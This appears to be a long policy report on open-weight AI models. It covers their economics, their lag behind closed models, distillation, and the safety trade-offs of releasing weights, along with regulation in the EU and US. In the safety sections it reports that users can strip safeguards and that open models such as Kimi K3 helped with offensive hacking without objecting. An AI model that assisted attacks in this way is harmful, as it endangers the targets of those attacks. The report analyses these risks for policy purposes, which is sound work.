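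Large companies are buying the platforms that developers use to find and run AI models, including open ones. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, which directs requests to hundreds of models, for a reported $7.5 billion. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, says the platform has more than 3 million models and 200,000 companies. He promises that it will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since the platform would be worth less if it drove developers away. But the assurance is Nvidia's own, and the largest seller of AI chips will own the place where most people go to find open models.

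The supply of chips also limits how far competition between hosts can lower prices. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open model's list price. Other companies could keep selling the same model for less, but only if they had spare chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. In a shortage, chip owners can charge more regardless of which model their customers prefer.

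Widder, Whittaker and West wrote when Meta was the most prominent developer of open models. The market for models has since become more competitive than their argument might have suggested. Moonshot, founded in 2023, now sells a model that competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their point about the other layers has held up better.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up

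2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H100, a common high-end AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

so K3 needs at least 18 of them. In practice they come in servers of eight, which means three servers. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, because the 4-bit format adds a scaling number for every small group of weights and parts of the model are presumably stored more precisely. That raises the minimum to 20 chips. For each token the model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, or "experts", but it chooses a different set each time, so all of them have to be in memory.

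None of this leaves much room for working memory, which holds the text of each conversation in progress and grows with its length and the number of users. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with real customers, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips. The Allen Institute's cost estimate for OLMo 3 implied a rent of about $2 an hour for each H100. At that rate, 64 of them for a year would cost

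64 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.1 million

At $15 per million output tokens, the same money would buy about 75 billion tokens from Moonshot, or roughly 200 million a day. That threshold would be lower for a customer who also sends the model a lot of text, since Moonshot also charges for input, and higher for one who rents newer chips or has to hire engineers. Very few organisations produce that much text, so most would save money by using a host. Analysts cited by Outlook Business also expect few users to run K3 on their own machines, and describe the large cloud companies as the main route to business customers.

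Anyone can download K3's weights, but those able to run the model without a hosting provider are mostly large companies, governments and well-funded laboratories. A research group with four H100s has less than a quarter of the memory needed to run it.

Smaller models give such a group more independence but are less capable. On the general capability index that Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The disadvantage also shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of a year or less before.

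### Why open models reach production less often

Cost is only one reason organisations stay with closed suppliers. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the results of the survey behind Mozilla's report. The survey, from May 2026, covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But 51% of the developers using open models had one in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

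Respondents complained most often about computing costs, but 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and updates, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough.

SlashData argues that the gap comes from immature tools rather than a shortage of money or skill. Among professional developers, the share with a closed model in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at the largest companies, while the share with an open model rises only from 53% to 57%. If resources were the obstacle, large companies should be much more likely than small ones to have open models in production.

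The gap between open and closed models in production use may also reflect how bigger companies approve software. Small businesses put both kinds into production at almost the same rate, so nearly all of the gap comes from bigger companies. These are the companies most likely to have security reviews, purchasing departments and lawyers who worry about an unfamiliar licence or a Chinese developer. Closed providers usually supply the certificates these departments ask for, including one for American health-privacy rules. Half the developers also use both kinds of model, and some may experiment with the open one but put the closed one into service.

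Large customers seem to pay for someone to take responsibility, which they don't get by downloading an open model. Hosting companies can take that responsibility, which helps explain why open models lead to new suppliers more readily than to self-sufficient customers.

### How far behind the frontier

The price that a closed developer can charge depends on how much better its model is, so the size of the lead matters for power. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla arrived at 4.4 months by looking at the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its data, the length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months implies a ratio of

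2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model could complete half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, an open model that far behind could complete half of those that take about seven hours.

The newest figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who defines the lag on a given day as

lag = today − the first day a public closed model reached the best open model's score

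On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score among open models, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. A figure taken on release day therefore makes open models look closer than they are for most of the year.

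Other tests show a longer delay. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In October, Barry of Epoch AI found a six-to-seven-month gap in hacking and related skills, reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Developers can train a model towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap somewhat. These figures also leave out models that labs use internally but haven't released.

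A delay of three to eight months matters little for most purposes, such as sorting a bank's letters from customers. It matters much more in work where being first brings a lasting advantage, such as AI research, and the largest companies keep their position there.

### Who pays, and why

Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but nobody trains a large model that way, because someone has to pay for chips and electricity as well as labour. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, names money and Chinese industrial policy as two big factors that the debate sometimes ignores. Artzi is a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, and discloses this in the essay. Artzi scrutinises academics' interests like everyone else's, because open models are "a lifeline for academic research", including Artzi's own.

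Chip sellers have the clearest motive. Nvidia earns money whenever anyone trains or runs a model, and Artzi adds that open models could also protect its business, because if many developers share the market, perhaps none will become rich enough to design its own chips, as Google has. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Cloud companies rent out the machines that run open models, so Amazon has a reason to release Ergo even though it has also invested in Anthropic.

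Openness can help advertise a new developer. Moonshot kept its first model closed and attracted little interest, so it published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. It also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3 and paused new subscriptions at the launch. Letting other companies host the model solves that problem, and the licence brings in some of the money. Investors cover much of the cost. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent.

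The Chinese government's role is harder to establish. Artzi thinks an industrial policy of cheap support for a strategic industry is "likely" behind the country's open models, since it would fit what China has done in other industries. But Artzi also says outsiders can't tell how independent the labs are. If there is such a policy, Chinese taxpayers are helping to pay for the low prices American companies enjoy, and will keep doing so as long as their government finds it useful.

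Meta's record shows that a company can stop or restrict open releases when its strategy changes. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through its own service. It later returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, but under a stricter licence. People who had built on Llama could keep the weights they had, but had no say in whether there would be a successor. Alibaba has also begun to offer some of its strongest Qwen models only on its own cloud.

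Public money is the main way to fund open models without depending on sales of something else. More than 1,000 researchers helped build BLOOM, a 2022 model covering 46 natural languages, which was trained using a French grant of computing time worth about €3 million. That is a small fraction of what a frontier model now costs, so governments would have to spend far more to keep a public model near the frontier.

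### Following by distillation

One way to catch up cheaply is to learn from a model that someone else paid to develop. A developer that wants to distil a closed model usually does the following:

1. Collect prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as repairing a large program.
2. Send them to the closed model and save the answers, including the commands it ran along the way.
3. Throw out the bad answers, with automatic checks where possible.
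4. Fine-tune its own pretrained model on the rest.

The last step uses the same penalty as pretraining, except that the tokens to predict come from the closed model (the teacher).

Buying a model's answers is cheap compared with doing the research behind them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of training R1. If each ran to 5,000 tokens, buying that many from Fable would take 4 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at its July price of $50 per million. Fable's developer may have spent far more learning to produce those answers.

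Distillation has limits. The developer still needs a strong pretrained model, because a weak one can imitate the style of an expert answer without being able to solve new problems. Some closed services also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which leaves out much of what a student model could learn from. Distillation alone rarely produces a model better than its teacher, though a developer can then use reinforcement learning to improve it further.

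How much of the Chinese labs' progress came from distillation is disputed. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had separately accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder.

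Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that in July talks Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Artzi notes that some researchers doubt the accusations because the timing doesn't fit or the technique wouldn't work well enough.

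K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws but strong elsewhere, which The Decoder sees as some support for the accusation. Distillation might produce this pattern, since closed models often refuse to help exploit flaws and would give a student model little to copy. But the evidence is thin, because a lab that had simply spent less effort on hacking skills would get the same results.

Published work shows that Chinese labs contribute their own ideas. DeepSeek described GRPO before releasing R1, and Moonshot's method for stabilising large training runs is available to anyone, including American labs. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Inkling drew on Kimi K2.5, and the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to build its own model, Composer 2.

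### Dependence on the leaders

If distillation accounts for much of open models' progress, they are, in Artzi's word, "hitchhiking" on the frontier labs' spending. They could still help keep prices down. Generic drug makers also depend on research that others paid for, and patients still benefit from their drugs. But a patent gives a drug company about twenty years to recover its costs, whereas a frontier lab may have three months before a cheaper model matches its own. In theory, open models could undercut the labs so much that the labs stop paying for the research both depend on. Anthropic's revenue suggests this hasn't happened so far.

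Open models are weakest as a counterweight when the leading companies keep their best models for internal use, because nobody else can then distil them. Half of the researchers interviewed about automated AI research expected labs to do this. Followers would then have to do more of the exploration themselves. Chinese labs now have the staff to attempt it, but they have far fewer chips, and their lag would probably grow. Open models can therefore limit what the largest companies charge for older capabilities, but they have much less influence over how those companies use the newest ones.

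Customers who switch to open models may also come to depend on a different group of companies. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Some of those companies share investors, and Alderson worries that the Chinese state might one day merge them, as it did with the country's train makers.

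Relying on a Chinese open model is still quite different from relying on a foreign service. An American host can run K3 without sending customers' data to Moonshot, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing can switch off a copy someone has already downloaded. The weights do reflect the developer's choices about values, including any refusals on Chinese politics that it trained in, but users can try to change these, as Perplexity did with R1. Moonshot's revenue-sharing contracts weaken this independence a little. Interconnected points out that a signed agreement gives the American government a transaction to forbid, while it is uncertain whether courts would let it forbid a simple download.

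Customers depend on the Chinese labs mostly for the next model. If Beijing told the labs to stop publishing, or investors stopped funding them, existing copies would keep working but slowly fall behind. By Raschka's measure, someone who used Kimi K3.1 Pro for another year, with no better open model available, would be 458 days behind, or about 15 months.

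## What does openness cost in safety, and how have governments responded?

A downloaded model cannot be withdrawn, so a hospital that depends on it can keep using it, but so can a criminal who uses it to break into the hospital's computers. In July 2026, a large group of technology companies and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly about how much this matters.

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

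The companies' letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July, soon after reports that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, and there were more than 270 by 3 August. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and OpenAI signed later.

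The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models, increase competition, and give customers more control. They ask the US government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control a model after releasing it and nobody can easily trace or reverse others' changes.

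Amodei replied on Anthropic's website within days. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also opposed a ban on American companies using open models, partly because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse of open models. He wants Washington to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

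Both sides say targeted measures should deal with distillation, but they describe the problem differently. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and object only to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Amodei describes operations backed by an authoritarian state and wants the government to deter them.

Each side would benefit financially from what it recommends. Anthropic sells closed models, and cheap open models limit what it can charge. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and it can afford safety tests more easily than a start-up can. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal, and the tests would apply to Anthropic too.

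Many of the signatories, such as Nvidia, Amazon and Fireworks, earn money when people run open models. Uber and Spotify presumably want cheap AI. OpenAI fits this pattern less well because it earns its money from closed models, though it also publishes some open ones.

Amodei rejected two claims he found in the letter: that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Both claims depend on what a developer can still do about a model after releasing it.

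### What a developer gives up

A closed model runs on machines that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can see every request. It can look for patterns of abuse, ban a customer, correct a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A downloaded model runs on the user's hardware and sends nothing back, so the developer doesn't know who is using it or for what, and can't stop them.

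People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and some weaken them by accident while adapting the model for harmless work. Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open models even though Meta's licence forbade it.

Openness also makes it harder to ensure that AI-generated content is labelled. A closed service can add a hidden watermark to everything its model produces, which helps investigators trace a fake video. Tse and colleagues point out that someone running a private copy of an open model can leave the watermark out.

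Companies that host open models can restore some of this control. Most people use a model as large as Kimi K3 through a host, which can monitor them much as a closed developer would. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group could publish an altered version for others to use, and the hardware needed to run the largest models is only a temporary barrier, because much smaller models soon catch up.

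A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back, so a developer who is unsure has a reason to wait. Suppose further tests have a probability *p* of finding a danger that would cause harm H, and the delay would cost users B in lost benefits. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × H > B

If *p* is 1%, the possible harm has to be more than 100 times the lost benefits. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it is very unlikely for one that translates Basque.

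### Whether openness helps with safeguards

Amodei slightly overstates the letter's claim when he describes it as an assertion that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop. The letter's wording is that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Amodei is also cautious, saying only that the opposite is at least as likely.

People disagree partly because they treat developing safeguards and keeping them in place as the same job. Open weights help researchers invent and test safeguards. Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which warns about the dangers of open models, needs access to weights for some of its own safety research. But open weights also make it harder to ensure that safeguards stay in place, because each user decides whether to keep them.

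The signatories compare AI with open-source software, in which many people look for flaws and anyone can install the fix. But a flaw in ordinary software mainly endangers the people who run it, and installing the fix protects them even if attackers keep the old version. With an AI model, the danger may come from the person running it, who then has good reason to keep the old version.

So far, the safeguards on leading open models have been weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered tests of the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting in a joint British and American test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best closed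 models in ability but far behind them in safety. These results may partly reflect the priorities of particular companies, but any developer has less reason to spend money on a safeguard that users can remove.

### Marginal risk

A dangerous ability in an open model adds little danger if everyone can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this observation into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible:

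marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

An analyst using Kapoor and colleagues' method first identifies a specific threat, then estimates how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that research on several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

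The result depends heavily on what would happen without the release. If a competitor is going to publish an equally capable open model in three months, a developer can argue that releasing now adds only three months of harm. The competitor can make the same argument, and both release their models.

Small increases can also add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable. For example, if ten releases each raise the expected harm by 5% over the level just before, the total rises by a factor of

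1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Each developer would report a marginal risk of 5%, but the expected harm would be 63% higher than at the start. According to the same report, the benefits of openness may still outweigh the additional risk, so the method doesn't favour either side in advance.

### Cyberattacks

Closed models could help with hacking before comparable open models appeared, so the marginal risk of open models depends partly on the delay between the two. AISI measured this delay with 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to break fully into one of these networks.

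GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, and none had active defenders. It also warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models had made in April. The later test of Kimi K3 gives some support to that warning, since K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

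AISI describes the delay as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. A company that installs security updates within a week can probably make good use of four months, but a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated for years may get no benefit.

A model's price may matter as much as its ability. A long run on AISI's network cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts with the closed models or about 8,400 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but someone attacking thousands of badly defended targets may not need the best model.

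In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders, who he thinks can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an automated program crashes a stranger's network, but a company that runs one on its own network could shut itself down. Software makers had issued fixes at record rates that summer, and no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared.

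By November, the agency was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It largely attributed the lower cost of attacks to widely available hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without the developer's permission. The agency found that attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but were not exploiting any new kind of weakness.

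This is the best public evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't measure the marginal risk. Someone who lost access to open models could turn to a reseller instead, so counting every attack that used an open model would exaggerate the effect of openness. Those attacks would probably cost more, though, and a developer or host that finds a reseller's account can shut it down.

Open models also help defenders. A bank can run one on its own machines to search confidential code for flaws, and no government order can take the model away during an emergency. On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that open models have made familiar attacks cheaper without giving attackers many new abilities. It doesn't support a confident claim that broad access favours defenders, and the agency's warnings suggest that it favours attackers.

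### Biology

Amodei's case is stronger for biology, where defence is much slower than in software. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case.

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can already find a lot of biology in textbooks and scientific papers, but still needs materials and laboratory skill. The marginal risk of an open model is the additional chance that it helps someone overcome one of these obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

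Comparing only the models' abilities could therefore be misleading. An open model with the same knowledge of biology as a closed one could still add risk, because the closed model refuses many dangerous requests and its developer watches for people who try to get around the refusals.

OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking. It was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

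The test was sensible because it measured what a determined user could get from the weights, rather than how the model behaved on release day. But the company that ran it wanted to publish the model, and the result applies only to models of that generation. AISI cautions against assuming that its results on hacking carry over to biology.

Some defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop an attacker from buying materials. Such checks would also let society tolerate more capable open models.

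### Tests and staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should open a model in stages, going further only as they show that the risks are manageable, rather than choose between fully open and fully closed. For example, a developer might let selected researchers examine a model first, then offer it as a monitored service, and publish the weights last, with a chance to stop at each stage.

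The most detailed version of this idea is the risk management framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, which sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions, because even altered versions would be acceptably safe. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

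To place a model in a zone, the developer considers what the model could do in the worst case, who might misuse it, where people might run it, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should enter a more restrictive zone at a lower capability level than a closed one, because the developer can't rely on monitoring. They also recommend testing a model after deliberately altering it, and repeating the tests after any major change in its data, training or tools.

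Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, helped write the framework and has already used staged release. With GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after its safety checks. So a company can delay a release and still call itself an open developer.

The framework sets no numerical threshold for its four considerations combined and leaves the final decision to the developer's overall judgement. It also suggests lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. This saves small developers a lot of work, but as closed models improve, a model that would have needed thorough tests in January might need few in December, even though it would be no less dangerous to an unprepared hospital.

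The mandatory tests Amodei proposes for open and closed models have a similar aim. He says recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models. He thinks the rules would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons because they threaten it too. His proposal does not specify how strict the tests should be. If a model failed only because outsiders could alter it, its developer could sell it as a closed service but not publish it, which would be a partial ban in practice.

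### Safeguards that survive release

The most promising technical approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models with safeguards added later, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

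The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request, and Tse and colleagues note that researchers don't know which training documents produce which abilities. Filtering is presumably harder for hacking than for biology, because repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the knowledge needed to exploit it. Removing research on dangerous viruses from the training data also makes a model less useful to people working on vaccines.

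Modular training is meant to avoid this loss. Developers train the model so that what it learns from sensitive documents ends up mainly in one separate group of weights. They can then leave that group out of the public download and keep the complete model for vetted laboratories. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on such methods, and Amodei cites them as a reason for hope. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this kind of separation only at small scale.

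Developers have also tried to make ordinary safeguards harder to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this work promising but difficult to do robustly. For now, a developer with a dangerous model has no reliable way to publish all of its weights safely.

Filtering and modular training also require developers to decide on everyone's behalf, before training begins, which knowledge is dangerous. Outsiders can't easily restore what a filter removed. This is intentional, but it means that making an open model safer in this way also limits how much its users can change it.

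### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of some open models from some of its duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer then doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, as Thinking Machines Lab did for Inkling.

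The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers often estimate the figure by multiplying the number of active weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. For Inkling, that gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

so Inkling is just over the line. An estimate for OLMo 3, based on its chips and training time, comes to about a fifth of the threshold. A developer above the line can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. If that fails, it has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

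A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that it acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and emphasizes safeguards and documentation beforehand. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that substantially changes a model can take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission's guidance sets the threshold for a substantial change at roughly a third of the computation used to train the original, so very few people who fine-tune a model will reach it.

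The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. As of December 2026, the exemption spares small and medium-sized open models some paperwork, but the largest ones face nearly the same rules as closed models. Revenue limits like Moonshot's probably disqualify a model from the exemption, because the Commission's guidance excludes licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission.

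Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger. A developer can use distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, to reach a given ability with less computation. The resulting model might fall below the threshold yet be more dangerous than some models above it.

### The United States

American policy has generally favoured open models. In 2024 the NTIA, a technology policy agency in the Commerce Department, recommended that the government gather evidence about the risks of open models before deciding what to do. President Trump's AI plan the following year encouraged developers to publish open models for anyone in the world to download and modify, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025).

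On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating voluntary government tests of advanced models up to 30 days before their release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks and another official pushed for wording that ruled out a mandatory licence. The White House presented the details to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the tests cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that neither condition is clearly defined.

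Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting policy confirmed that it would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the exemption covers Chinese open models as well as American ones.

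The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the policy by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and relationships with the government, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. The lifecycles do differ, but that is a reason to test open models first, because a government can act on them only before release, while it can still act against a closed model afterward, as it did with Fable 5.

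A better defence is that the best open models were not at the frontier, and that a voluntary American test would not have reached the Chinese companies that make most of them. Government testers also don't need a developer's permission to examine published weights. The British and American institutes did so with Kimi K3, though too late to prevent its release.

At the same meeting on 4 August, administration officials told companies they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

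As of December, the White House has not publicly confirmed the change, and outsiders can't check because it has kept the rules secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published them, and according to The Information it was still refusing to release details in early November. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers are at a particular disadvantage because officials largely left them out of the preview that the big companies received. They may have to prepare for tests that only their competitors have read about.

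Even the reported change might make little difference. If "frontier-level" means equal to the best closed model, no open model qualified on 3 December by Raschka's measure.

### Proposals against Chinese models

The ban that prompted the July letter would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. It might have made them less dependent on Chinese developers and on any assumptions built into the models, but it would have done very little to prevent misuse, because criminal hackers could ignore the ban.

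An article from Tech Policy Press argues for a different ban, on any open model that fails a government safety test. It accepts that some criminals would still get the weights, but compares the ban to gun laws, which can improve public safety without stopping every criminal. Most people download models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law.

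The argument is reasonable for a model as large as Kimi K3, because running it takes a lot of hardware. It is weaker for small models, which people can copy as easily as a film. Tse and colleagues also list ModelScope, a Chinese platform, among the main places to find open models, and American law has little power there. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise concludes that export controls can still help after a developer publishes weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

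A Brookings article opposes a ban on Chinese models for economic reasons. It compares the ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, and argues that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes instead that the United States make developing its own safer open models a national priority. By Raschka's measure, Americans who switched from Chinese open models to American ones would now lose 84 days of progress, the gap between Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

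In August, limits on the use of Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately" from the testing rules, according to a person quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). As of early December, the administration has not announced a general ban on these models, and American companies can still download their weights. The US government also has not published a rule for deciding when an open model is too dangerous to release.

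## Could outsiders gain knowledge and oversight without released weights?

Some models may turn out to be too dangerous to publish, and companies will keep many others closed for commercial reasons. Outsiders still have an interest in studying these models and checking developers' claims about them. Several arrangements would give outsiders some of the benefits of downloading a model, and sometimes benefits a download lacks, without making the weights public.

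| Arrangement | Who gains | What they can do | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Run, inspect and alter the model | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Vetted deep access | Selected researchers | Inspect and test a closed model under agreed conditions | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| Protection for independent testing | Researchers acting in good faith | Probe a public service without fear of a ban or a lawsuit | The developer, or the legislature if it is a legal right |
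| Required disclosure | Everyone | Read what developers have to publish | The legislature |
| Evaluators inside labs | A few specialists | See internal data and question staff | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| Public AI | People the programme serves | Use models and chips at public expense | The government that pays |
| Collective governance | Members of the project | Help decide what a model learns | The members, or whoever supplies the chips |

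### Deep access for vetted researchers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors miss too much with black-box access alone and should have white-box access as well. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Most open-weight releases leave out much of this material, so a vetted auditor with such access could know more about a closed model than the public knows about an open one.

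The developer can protect the weights by having auditors run experiments through a special interface, work in a secure room, or sign a confidentiality agreement. But it usually chooses the auditors, and it can decline to invite them back after an unwelcome result.

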